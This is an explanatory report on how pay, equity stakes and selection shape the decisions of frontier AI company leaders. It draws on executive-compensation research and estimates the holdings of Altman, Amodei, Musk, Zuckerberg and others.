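# How incentives and selection shape the leaders of frontier AI companies: what the evidence shows

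## What could explain how an AI company's leader behaves?

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Only a handful exist, and their leaders decide when to release a model, how long to test it first and what to tell governments and the public about its risks. These decisions could reflect a leader's personality or the position they hold. Researchers who study chief executives in general have put much of their effort into the position: what the executive owns, who can dismiss them, and how people come to hold such jobs. The distinction matters because replacing a hasty leader solves the problem if the haste is particular to that person, but if the job rewards haste, the successor will probably be hasty too.

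These are the companies and their leaders as of December 2026.

| Company | Leader | Post | Founder or appointed manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Chief executive | Co-founder |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Co-founder |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Senior vice president, reporting to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet | Appointed manager, as is Pichai |
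| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive | Co-founder |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Chief executive | Founder |

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive on 5 August to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, he and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over without the title of chief executive.

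### Owners, managers and everyone else

A person hired to act for someone else may gain from doing things the employer does not want, and usually knows more than the employer about what is going on. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Adam Smith saw it in 1776 in the directors of joint-stock companies, who managed other people's money and, he thought, would never watch it as anxiously as partners watch their own.

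*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the standard modern treatment, defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. The principal spends money on monitoring and steering the agent, and the agent may spend money on guarantees of good conduct. Some loss remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

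Their central example is an owner who runs a company and likes expensive offices. While the owner holds all the shares, each dollar the company spends on carpets costs the owner a dollar. If the owner sells 5% of the shares and stays on as manager, a dollar of carpet costs the manager only 95 cents, so the manager buys a little more. In general, a manager who keeps a fraction α of the shares bears α dollars of every dollar the company wastes, so the temptation to waste money grows as α shrinks.

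Investors can anticipate this. Suppose the company would be worth V\* under a sole owner but only V′ once the manager behaves like a part-owner. Buyers of the fraction 1 − α will pay (1 − α)V′ for it, and the manager's remaining shares are worth αV′, so the manager ends up with V′ in total. The manager therefore bears the whole loss, V\* − V′.

That result depends on there being a sale. Someone harmed by a badly tested AI model may never have bought anything from its maker, and so never had the chance to insist on a lower price. An AI leader's interests can conflict with those of both the shareholders and the public, but only the shareholders can protect themselves this way.

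Jensen and Meckling used carpets as an illustration, but they thought the more important conflict was probably over effort, since a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for new ventures or learn about new technologies. Worries about AI leaders tend to be about too much zeal rather than too little effort. The model also assumes that outside owners care about their shares only as wealth, which fits some AI companies badly. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, is a nonprofit that appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. Jensen would have thought such arrangements relevant. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) describes his central idea as being about conflicts of interest and how different forms of organisation raise or lower the cost of managing them.

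The 1976 paper warns that "the firm is not an individual." A question about what OpenAI or Meta wants is therefore about particular people and the contracts between them.

### Three explanations of one early release

The principal-agent problem gives a leader a possible reason to act against other people's interests, but it doesn't establish whether a particular leader acted for that reason.

A company's safety team asks for eight more weeks to test a new model. A rival is about to launch. The chief executive, who has a large equity stake (shares or rights to shares in the company), releases the model after two weeks.

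A leader's decision to release a model early could be an incentive effect, a change in what a person does caused by the rewards and penalties of the position. The position may have rewarded launching first, and most people in it would have done the same. The decision could also reflect a selection effect, a pattern among the holders of a position caused by who seeks it, gets it and keeps it. Investors may back founders who launch early, while cautious candidates drop out or never apply. Or the cause could be the leader's own character. A character claim attributes a lasting disposition, such as recklessness, to someone, which is a much stronger claim than that the person once released a model early.

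The explanations come apart when something changes.

| If the cause is | A successor arrives by the usual route, with the same rewards | The same leader stays, but launching first no longer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Early releases continue | The leader waits for the tests |
| Selection | Early releases continue, because the successor passed through the same filter | Little changes at first; over the years the job draws different people |
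| This leader's character | Early releases probably stop | Early releases continue |

Neither change alone is enough to identify the cause. A successor who also rushes could be responding to the rewards or just be the same sort of person as the predecessor. Appointing someone from well outside the usual pool would help more, because the outsider would soon rush too if the rewards are the cause, but would wait if selection is.

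A more innocent possibility is that the chief executive read the early results and sincerely concluded that six more weeks of testing would add nothing. If so, the company's releases should come earlier when test results are clean than when they are not, regardless of what rivals are doing.

Real cases probably involve both incentives and selection. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, measured the effects of both at Safelite, an American company that fits car windows. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite moved its workers from hourly wages to pay per piece, and output per worker rose by about 36% according to this working paper, or 44% according to the 2000 journal version. In the working paper, more than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more under the new scheme, which is an incentive effect. Some of the rest came from selection, because the most productive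 workers left less often and the company could hire better ones.

One change in pay can affect both how hard people work and who takes the job. Under an hourly wage W, everyone who meets the minimum earns the same, so an able fitter earns nothing extra by exceeding it and may do better elsewhere. The new scheme paid whichever was larger, W or *be* − *K*, where *e* is output, *b* is the rate per piece and *K* is a fixed deduction. The least able workers took W and worked as before. The most able could now earn more, so they stayed, and others like them applied. Average ability rose even though no individual had become abler. To isolate the effect of incentives, a researcher therefore has to track the same people before and after the change in rewards.

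In *Output-based Pay* (2002), Lazear saw little hope that tying executives' pay more tightly to profit would give them the right incentives, because the executive makes the effort and other people collect most of the gain. This free-riding argument is weaker where a founder owns a large part of the company. The paper's subtitle names two alternatives to incentives, retention and sorting, which are both forms of selection.

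Money is only one of the rewards of the position. In *CEO compensation* (2023), a survey by Edmans, Gosling and Dirk Jenter, directors and investors rated intrinsic motivation and reputation as stronger motivators of chief executives than incentive pay. The survey collected opinions about executives and did not measure their behavior, but it is a reason to count more than salary as an incentive. For example, a leader who wants to be remembered for building the first superhuman machine is also responding to a reward of the position, though pay tables don't include it.

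### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Directors, consultants and the executives themselves design pay contracts in response to features of the company and the executive that outside researchers cannot see. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), in their survey *Executive Compensation*, call it "extraordinarily difficult" to identify what such contracts cause. For example, a company whose strategy depends on bold bets will sensibly offer pay that rewards them. Such pay will then be correlated with risk-taking across companies even if it never changed a decision. Studies of how leaders are chosen have the same problem, because a board that has already decided to race its competitors will look for a leader inclined to do so.

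With only five companies, a leader's trait can also easily match a company's behavior by chance. Suppose two of the five release their models early. There are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so a trait that exactly two of the leaders share has a one-in-ten chance of matching the early releasers by luck. Someone who tries ten unrelated traits of this kind has about a 65% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The comparison of founders with appointed managers is even weaker, because it sets four companies against only one, Google DeepMind, which differs from the others in many ways besides who founded it.

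Most of the relevant records are also private. To tell haste from honest judgement, an outsider would need the test results available on the day of the decision and some account of how the leader weighed them, but usually has only public statements. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Leaders who meant this and leaders who mainly wanted the public's trust would both say it, so outsiders can't use such a statement to infer any leader's motives. Jeff Dean came closer to describing an incentive from the inside. He left his post as Google's chief scientist in August 2026 to co-found a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose). According to *Demis Hassabis steps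 down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), he said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. His account is informed, but he was also explaining the advantages of the company he was starting.

The handover at Google DeepMind is an imperfect version of the replacement test in the table above, because more than the leader changed. Nolan reported that the next flagship model was months behind its June target when Hassabis stepped aside. By late November, releases had sped up. But the leader's title and reporting line changed at the same time as the person, and Pichai also wrote to staff that day about the need to move fast. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while", so some of the leadership was already in place before the handover. In The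 News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu gave another cause: AI systems were helping to build their successors. Any of these could account for the speed, and we can't observe how quickly Google DeepMind would have released models that autumn under Hassabis.

### What different kinds of comparison can show

The weakest evidence is a correlation, a tendency of two things to occur together. If founder-led companies release models sooner, the founders may be the reason, or the companies may be young, which could explain both why they release sooner and why their founders are still in charge.

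Matching deals with part of this problem. The researcher pairs each founder-led company with a manager-led one of similar age, size and industry, and compares only within the pairs. Those similarities can't explain any difference that remains, but unmeasured factors, such as the founder's temperament or the board's plans, still can. Matching also needs a large pool of companies, and almost none are similar enough to OpenAI or Anthropic to pair with them.

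A natural experiment can provide the strongest evidence, because chance or an outside rule changes one factor and lets researchers separate its effect from others. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter describe one by Flammer and Bansal, who studied shareholder votes on whether to reward executives for long-term results. Close votes are decided largely by chance, so companies where a proposal narrowly passed were probably similar to those where one narrowly failed. Companies where the proposal narrowly passed went on to have higher long-term profitability and sales growth, after a slight dip. The result may not apply to companies where the vote wasn't close, and the new pay may have worked partly by changing who stayed in the job.

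Edmans and colleagues find almost no natural experiments of this quality in executive pay. They also think that researchers who are too eager for such experiments can end up relying on invalid ones or asking very narrow questions, when careful description would have taught them more. Most of the evidence on AI leaders is descriptive, and this argument gives some reason to think it can still be useful.

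### From ordinary companies to AI companies

Most of what researchers know about executive pay concerns chief executives of American public companies. The median chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large listed firms, earned $10.1 million in 2014. Findings about these executives may not apply to a founder whose fortune and place in history both depend on one company. The findings are also averages. Even if a study of a thousand firms establishes that a reward makes executives in general take more risk, it provides very little evidence about whether that reward influenced a particular decision by Altman, Amodei or Musk.

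Corporate research mostly measures share prices, profits and investment, so a pay scheme that "works" in that research works for shareholders. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter point out in their survey that shareholders may knowingly choose pay that raises the value of their shares at the expense of workers, lenders or the environment. The company usually bears some of the cost through higher wages or interest rates, but not always. For example, lenders who expect the government to rescue a bank charge it nothing extra for its risks. If an AI model's worst harms would fall on people who have no dealings with the company that made it, aligning the company's leader more closely with shareholders does nothing to protect those people and could make matters worse. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter advise that in such cases, restricting the harmful activity directly is often more effective than regulating executive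 pay.

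## What do shares and options do to a chief executive's decisions?

American public companies pay their chief executives largely in company shares, stock options and restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the share price rises, the executive can buy at the fixed price and keep the difference. If it falls, the executive lets the option lapse and loses nothing more. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share later if the executive meets a condition, most often staying in the job for a certain time.

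Granted shares or options vest when they become the executive's own. Most grants take three to five years to vest in full, and executives who leave early usually forfeit whatever has not vested. The vesting dates therefore determine how soon an executive can turn a higher share price into cash.

By the end of the 1990s, options made up about half of S&P 500 chief executives' pay, according to *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017). Options became less common after an accounting change in 2005, but many companies replaced them with shares that work much like options. These shares vest only if the company reaches a target, and they pay more the further the company exceeds it.

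### Why an option rewards risk

Suppose a share trades at $100. One executive holds a share, and another holds an option to buy a share at $100. The company can choose one of three plans, each as likely to go well as badly.

| Plan | Share price if it goes badly | Share price if it goes well | Average value of the share | Average value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $90 | $110 | $100 | $5 |
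| Bold | $50 | $150 | $100 | $25 |
| Bold and wasteful | $20 | $160 | $90 | $30 |

The executive with the share gains nothing on average by switching to the bold plan. The executive with the option gains $20, because the option pays $50 if the plan succeeds and nothing if it fails, however badly. The wasteful plan is even better for the executive with the option, although it costs shareholders an average of $10 a share.

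These are only averages, and most people also dislike large swings in their wealth. Researchers therefore use two measures. Delta is how much the executive's wealth changes when the share price rises by 1%, and vega is how much it changes when the volatility of the share price rises by one percentage point.

An executive with $1 million in shares has a delta of $10,000 and a vega of zero. Suppose the executive instead has $1 million in new five-year options. If the share's volatility is 30% a year, the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to value options, gives a value of about $26 each (ignoring interest and dividends), so $1 million is about 38,000 options. Their delta is about $24,000 and their vega about $32,000. With the options, the executive gains when volatility rises, but loses more than twice as much from a small fall in the share price as with the shares. A cautious executive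 might therefore take less risk. Shue and Townsend credit the economist Stephen Ross with showing in 2004 that theory alone can't determine which of the two effects is larger.

The balance also changes as an option ages. If the share in the example is worth $100 but the option allows its holder to buy at $20, the holder has about $80 to lose, and the vega of each option falls from 84 cents to 2 cents, making it almost a share. Chief Executive's *Stock Market’s Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes related research, in which a large rise in the paper value of options may sharply reduce risk-taking. Whether an executive with options gains from risk therefore depends on the price at which the options allow the executive to buy.

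### Do options lead executives to take more risk?

Boards adjust pay to the risks a company faces, so if options and risk are correlated, either could be causing the other. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* finds that boards responded to a sudden increase in business risk by reducing managers' exposure to the share price. Wang, Rajwani and Benischke (2026), in *The Effect of CEO Risk Tolerance on Pay Adjustment Decisions*, also study how boards adjust equity pay after an external shock.

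Shue and Townsend got around the problem by using the fact that many boards set option pay for several years at a time, most often two. Under a fixed-value plan, an executive receives options worth the same amount each year until the plan ends, and then the amount usually jumps. Different companies' plans end in different years, so whether an executive gets the increase in a given year depends mostly on the plan's schedule.

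An executive might push for an early renewal when business is good, which would bias the comparison. Shue and Townsend therefore used renewal dates predicted from the length of the previous plan instead of the actual dates. If an executive's plans began in 1990 and 1992, they predicted that the next would begin in 1994. Grants grew by about 15% more in the predicted renewal years than in other years, and Shue and Townsend tested whether the company's shares also became more volatile in those years.

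Shue and Townsend ran a separate test with fixed-number plans, which grant an executive the same number of options each year. A new option's value rises in proportion to the share price. In their illustration, an executive receives 28,128 options worth $1 million, and the share price then rises by 20%. On a fixed-number plan, the next grant is worth $1.2 million. On a fixed-value plan, the board grants fewer options, so the grant is still worth $1 million. An industry-wide boom, which no single executive causes, therefore raises option pay only for executives on fixed-number plans. They compared how risk changed after such booms at companies with each type of plan.

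The two tests produced similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. For a typical company in the sample, that is a modest rise in annual volatility, from 29% to about 30%. Chicago Booth's *Should You Give Your CEO Stock Options?*, which describes an earlier draft, also notes that the effect is smaller than in the popular story.

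Nearly half of the increase came from borrowing, which makes a company's share price swing more even if nothing else about the business changes. Shue and Townsend found no clear effect on investment.

This is strong evidence of an incentive effect, because the comparison follows executives who are already in the job. Shue and Townsend also found no significant change in risk in renewal years when option pay fell. If some other two-year cycle inside companies were responsible, risk should have risen in those years too.

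In *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, Wang found that when the 2005 accounting change weakened executives' incentives to take risks, the affected companies' total risk fell by 8% as they moved into safer but less promising lines of business. Shue and Townsend think the accounting change is a poor way to isolate the effect of options, because companies that cut options tended to grant more shares at the same time.

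Share price volatility is also a poor measure of the dangers people worry about in AI, because a company can double its debt without making any product less safe. Shue and Townsend estimated an effect about twice as large in finance and high technology, where executives may have other ways to raise risk, such as riskier product development. But with so few companies in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that new options had three to five times as much effect when they made up a large part of all the options the executive held. Another grant should therefore have little effect on a leader who already has a fortune in the company.

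### Why it matters when an executive can sell

A temporary rise in the share price can benefit executives who will sell soon much more than those who plan to keep their shares for years. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested whether this affects how much companies invest. They looked at how much of the chief executive's equity was due to vest each quarter, rather than at actual sales, because an executive who privately expects trouble may both sell shares and cut spending. Boards had mostly fixed the vesting dates years before, and executives tend to sell some of what vests to spread their risk or pay the tax.

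In data from 2006 to 2010, companies' investment growth was lower when more of their chief executive's equity vested. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity (roughly a typical variation) went with a fall in investment growth equal to 0.2% of the company's assets a year. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or $1.8 million a year for a company of median size. Companies were also more likely to issue good news about their coming earnings in quarters when more equity vested, and chief executives did much of their selling just after such announcements.

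This is a small cut for any single company. Executives have a reason to keep it small, because they usually have much more equity still to vest. On average, $785,000 vested in a quarter and another $5.7 million remained unvested.

The cut in investment may also have been good for the company, because if executives tend to spend too much, worrying about the share price could stop them wasting money. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of a drive for efficiency, such as lower operating costs, and found none. Boards may instead have arranged for equity to vest when good projects would run out. But they would have had to predict the exact quarter years in advance, and the result also held for grants made at least two years earlier. These tests can't completely rule out either explanation, because outsiders can see how much a company invests but not how good the abandoned projects were.

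A change in American accounting rules caused a much larger shift in vesting. In December 2004 the Financial Accounting Standards Board adopted FAS 123-R, which required companies to count the cost of stock options as an expense, including older options that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge for those older options by letting them vest immediately, and *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, by Ladika and Sautner, found that 723 did so. At those companies, chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

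The deadline depended on when a company's financial year ended. Companies with year-ends from June to December faced it first and were much more likely to remove vesting periods in 2005. Those with year-ends from January to May tended to do so in 2006. Most companies had chosen their financial year long before anyone proposed the rule, so the timing was close to random. Ladika and Sautner could therefore check whether each group cut investment in the year its own options vested.

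The median company that removed vesting periods cut investment by $14 million. These companies then reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose briefly. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they got.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Ladika and Sautner's 2014 draft put the cut at $3 million relative to the industry average, counting only capital spending, and the fall in research spending was statistically uncertain. That draft found that chief executives exercised six times as many options as before, while *Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner 2016) put it at three times as many. Some of these differences come from what was measured. The 2014 draft also found that the companies did about 14% worse than the stock market over the following two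 years, after adjusting for risk, which makes it less likely that they had only cut waste.

Vesting also affects who stays in the job. Sautner reported that the share of chief executives at these companies who left voluntarily rose from 6.9% to 11% after the options vested. A long vesting period can therefore have a selection effect as well as an incentive effect, because it can keep a leader who would otherwise have left.

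None of these researchers measured spending on safety. But safety testing, like the research that executives cut, costs money now and brings benefits later that investors can hardly see.

### When a board can measure only part of the job

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that paying more for the part of a job that an employer can measure may draw effort away from the part that it can't. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores gives them a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

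A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company puts effort *t*₁ into products and *t*₂ into safety testing. The board can measure the success of the products and pays an amount β for each unit of effort on them. It has no reliable measure of safety, so it pays nothing for that. The executive cares about safety anyway, and gets a personal satisfaction worth *s* from each unit of safety work. The total effort costs the executive

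½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *k*·*t*₁·*t*₂

where *k* is a number between 0 and 1. The larger it is, the more each task gets in the way of the other.

The executive keeps working on each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For products that means *t*₁ + *k*·*t*₂ = β, and for safety it means *t*₂ + *k*·*t*₁ = *s*. We can rewrite the safety equation as

*t*₂ = *s* − *k*·*t*₁

so every extra unit of product work takes away *k* units of safety work. A higher β leads to more product work and therefore to less testing.

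For example, suppose *k* is ½ and *s* is 1. If the board sets β at 1, the executive puts two-thirds of a unit into each task. If the board raises β to 2, product work triples to 2 units and safety work falls to zero. This change comes entirely from the pay, since the executive cares about safety as much as before. An observer who saw only the change in behaviour might wrongly conclude that the executive was careless by nature.

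A sensible board would allow for this when it sets the pay. If a unit of product work is worth *B*₁ to the company and a unit of safety work is worth *B*₂, the best rate is

β = (*B*₁ − *k*·*B*₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²))

where *r* is how strongly the executive dislikes risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure of product success. The bottom of the fraction contains the older argument for modest incentives, which is that strong ones expose the executive to a lot of luck. The top contains the multitask argument: the board has to subtract the value of the safety work that the bonus drives out. With *k* at ½, the best bonus is zero if safety work is worth twice as much as product work. The board should then just pay a salary.

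Even a board that does this calculation perfectly may pay too large a bonus, because *B*₂ is the value of safety to the company and leaves out harm to outsiders.

The result also depends on the two tasks competing. If safety testing helps make products that customers want, *k* could be negative, and paying for product success would then increase both kinds of work. The result further depends on the executive already having some reason to care about safety. If *s* were zero, an executive on a flat salary would do no testing.

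Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI company can do that by having one team build models and another test them. But the chief executive still has to choose between the two teams when the testers ask for more time, so separating the tasks doesn't remove the chief executive's own conflict.

### Option pay and product recalls

*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that, among companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), those that paid a larger share of their chief executive's compensation in options were more likely to recall products later, and had more recalls. The study covered 386 chief executives between 2004 and 2011 and compared option pay over two years with recalls in the following year. The paper's explanation is that options lead executives to favour speed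 and ambition over thoroughness, which allows more mistakes in how the company designs, makes and distributes its products.

This is only a correlation, since a board that wants to expand quickly may both grant more options and approve riskier products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, because they increase both when products are faulty and when a careful company quickly withdraws a product that a less careful one would have left on sale.

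The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), a summary from the researchers' university, quotes Adam Wowak as saying that founders were "more or less immune" to the effect of options. He suggested that founders care more about protecting their companies than about large payouts.

A less flattering explanation is that a founder who already owns a large part of the company has little to gain from one more option grant. Shue and Townsend's finding about executives with many existing options is consistent with this. Under either explanation, the result means that option pay has less effect on how careful founders are, not that founders are more careful than other executives. This matters for the frontier AI companies because most of them are still run by a founder.

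When a product fails, the executive also has to decide how to describe the failure. *Mixed Gambles in Product Recalls* (2025) examines how option pay affects the way companies present recalls, but most research on pay and honesty has been about company accounts.

### Does equity pay make executives less honest?

An executive with a large equity stake can gain by making profits look higher than they are. Researchers can't observe dishonesty directly, so they look for signs of it, such as a company having to correct its past accounts or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, accusing it of misstating them.

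Studies conflict on whether executives' equity incentives are linked to accounting irregularities. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, reviewed ten earlier studies. Eight had found more irregularities where executives had stronger equity incentives, but differed on which kind of equity was responsible. The other two had found no link. These differences were odd because many of the studies used overlapping samples and similar measures.

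Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker thought the usual methods might be at fault, because large, fast-growing companies tend to give their leaders more equity and could have more accounting trouble for other reasons. The researchers estimated each chief executive's expected equity incentives from factors such as the company's size, growth and board. They then paired executives who had similar expected incentives but different actual ones, as measured by delta.

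Across 4,559 pairs of companies from 2001 to 2005, the companies with stronger incentives had no more irregularities than the others, and if anything slightly fewer. For example, among pairs whose incentives differed by one step on a five-step scale, the companies with stronger incentives made 119 corrections related to manipulation in the following year, and the others made 153.

The paper describes this negative link as fragile. In several of its comparisons, a fairly small unmeasured difference between the paired executives, such as how much they like risk, could have produced the result. The same method, applied to an earlier sample of SEC cases, did show more cases among executives with the very strongest incentives.

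Armstrong and Larcker later returned to the question with new colleagues. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (2013) argued that earlier researchers had been wrong to concentrate on delta. Misreporting is a gamble because it raises the share price only until someone notices, and companies that the SEC takes action against lose 38% of their market value on average, according to research the paper cites. A high delta can encourage or discourage the gamble, since the executive gains more if the deception works and loses more if it fails, while vega only encourages it.

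Their data covered 2,446 companies between 1992 and 2009. Executives with a high delta seemed to misreport more, as several earlier studies had found, but in almost every test that link disappeared once the researchers took vega into account, while the link between vega and misreporting remained. Moving from the lowest tenth of companies by vega to the highest added three percentage points to the chance that a company would later have to correct its accounts because of fraud or misrepresentation.

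The average chance in any year was 3%, so this is a large effect. But the great majority of companies with high vega did not have to make such a correction.

Misreporting also rose within the same company when vega rose, so the link is less likely to exist just because some companies are more dishonest than others. This doesn't fully separate incentives from selection, because a company may have changed its executives between years. The vega measure covered the five best-paid executives together, and once it was included, the chief executive's own incentives added nothing to the prediction. Anyone who looks only at the chief executive's shares and options could therefore miss much of the pressure on a company's reporting.

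Jayaraman and Milbourn (2015), in *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting*, offered another reason for the conflicting results. They found that stronger equity incentives went with more misreporting only where the company's auditor lacked expertise in its industry. They found a similar pattern when they studied the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm whose clients suddenly had to find new auditors.

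These results may be compatible. An executive's temptation to misreport depends on whether equity pay rewards risk, and acting on it depends on the chance of getting caught. If an executive's delta is high mainly because of new options, vega will be high too, and a researcher who measures only delta will find a link with misreporting. If delta is high because of ordinary shares, the executive has a lot to lose, and there may be no link, or even a negative one. Differences in auditing between companies would make the results less consistent still. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different years and methods, which could account for some of the disagreement.

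Jayaraman and Milbourn found that companies with expert auditors gave their chief executives 14% more equity incentives than other companies did, presumably because the boards had less reason to fear manipulation. Similarly, paying an AI leader in equity might be less dangerous if competent outsiders could check the leader's statements about safety, although these studies tested only financial accounts.

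## What do AI company leaders stand to gain?

Most research on executive pay covers executives whose wealth comes from annual grants from their boards. Several AI leaders founded their companies and already own so much of them that their pay hardly matters. For example, Dario Amodei has a salary of $1.4 million at Anthropic, but he gains more than that if the share price rises by one cent.

### What each leader owns

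Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Its seven co-founders have almost equal stakes. According to the company's SEC filing, cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, each held between 231.8 million and 244.2 million shares on 30 September. Amodei had 240.6 million, about 1.4% of the company. All seven planned to sell some shares in the offering, but the filing left the amounts blank, so their stakes may be smaller now.

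The founders also receive equal pay, according to *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Amodei's salary was $654,167 in 2025 and rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. In 2026 he also received about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, together less than 2% of the shares he already had. Based on Shue and Townsend's results, grants of this size probably do little to change his behaviour.

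Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give 80% of their stake to philanthropy. Anthropic repeated the pledge in its filing but described it as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

Elon Musk has far more at stake. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, he owned about 5 billion shares, worth roughly $700 billion at the expected valuation (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing*). His 2025 salary was $54,080, the same as in 2019 (Fortune 2026).

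The SpaceX board also gave Musk two large share awards in early 2026, which Maloney describes in *Musk could earn US$760 bil from SpaceX pay packages*. The larger is for up to 1 billion shares in 15 equal parts. Musk receives all of it only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion, and none of it until at least a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. The smaller, a reworked version of an award he had at xAI, is for 302 million shares in 12 parts. Its market-value targets run from about $1.1 trillion to $6.6 trillion, and SpaceX must also build enormous data centres away from Earth. Neither award has a deadline, but Musk has to keep working at SpaceX.

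Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns much less of the company than its president and fellow co-founder, Greg Brockman. Altman confirmed in an interview published in October 2026 that he holds no direct equity (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Brockman entered the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in September 2026 with $25.5 billion. That was eight times Altman's fortune, according to The Business Index's *Greg Brockman Is Now Worth Eight Times More Than Sam Altman* (2026).

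Mark Zuckerberg's incentives also come from what he already owns. In its 2025 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, Meta reported that he took a $1 salary and received no bonus or new shares. He owned between 13% and 14% of the company.

Koray Kavukcuoglu's position is the hardest to assess. He had worked at DeepMind for 13 years before taking charge of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, so he has probably accumulated Alphabet shares. But American companies have to publish the pay of only a few top executives, so Alphabet's next annual disclosure, due in spring 2027, may not include his. Alphabet also has large businesses outside AI, so the success of one model affects its share price less than a similar success would affect Anthropic's.

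| Leader | Holding | Date | Gain if the company's value rises by 1% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 240.6 million shares | September 2026 | About $200 million at the offer price | Lichtenberg |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | About 5 billion shares, plus the two awards | May 2026 | About $7 billion, without the awards | Roytburg |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 13% to 14% of the company | Spring 2025 | About $1.3 billion for each $1 trillion Meta is worth | Meta's proxy statement |
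| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Total fortune of $25.5 billion | September 2026 | At most $255 million | The Business Index |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No direct equity | October 2026 | Very little | Dina |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind | Not public | | Unknown | |

### Ordinary shares and milestone awards

A founder's 240 million Anthropic shares were worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price. A 1% move in the price changes their value by about $199 million. If the founder gives away 80% of the shares, as pledged, the remaining 48 million are worth about $4 billion, and a 1% move changes their value by about $40 million.

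The founder loses as much from a fall in the share price as they gain from a rise of the same size. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on its second day of trading, a loss of about $2 billion for a holder of 240 million shares. The value of Amodei's stake depends heavily on the share price (high delta) but hardly at all on its volatility (low vega), because the options he can already exercise make up less than 1% of the stake. He therefore has no special reason to want a more volatile price.

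Musk's awards are more like options, because they pay nothing below their targets. In the earlier option example, the share price ends at $90 or $110 under the cautious plan, $50 or $150 under the bold plan, and $20 or $160 under the bold and wasteful plan. Suppose the executive earns a milestone share only if the price reaches $150. Musk owns very roughly five ordinary shares for each share in the larger award, so the last column combines five ordinary shares with one milestone share.

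| Plan | Average value of an ordinary share | Average value of a milestone share | Five ordinary shares and one milestone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $100 | $0 | $500 |
| Bold | $100 | $75 | $575 |
| Bold and wasteful | $90 | $80 | $530 |

On average, the executive does better with the wasteful plan than with the cautious one, even though the wasteful plan destroys value and most of the executive's wealth is in ordinary shares. An option to buy at $150 is worth nothing when the share price is exactly $150 and gains value gradually above that. The milestone share jumps from zero to $150 at that price, so the temptation to gamble is greatest when the price is just below the target.

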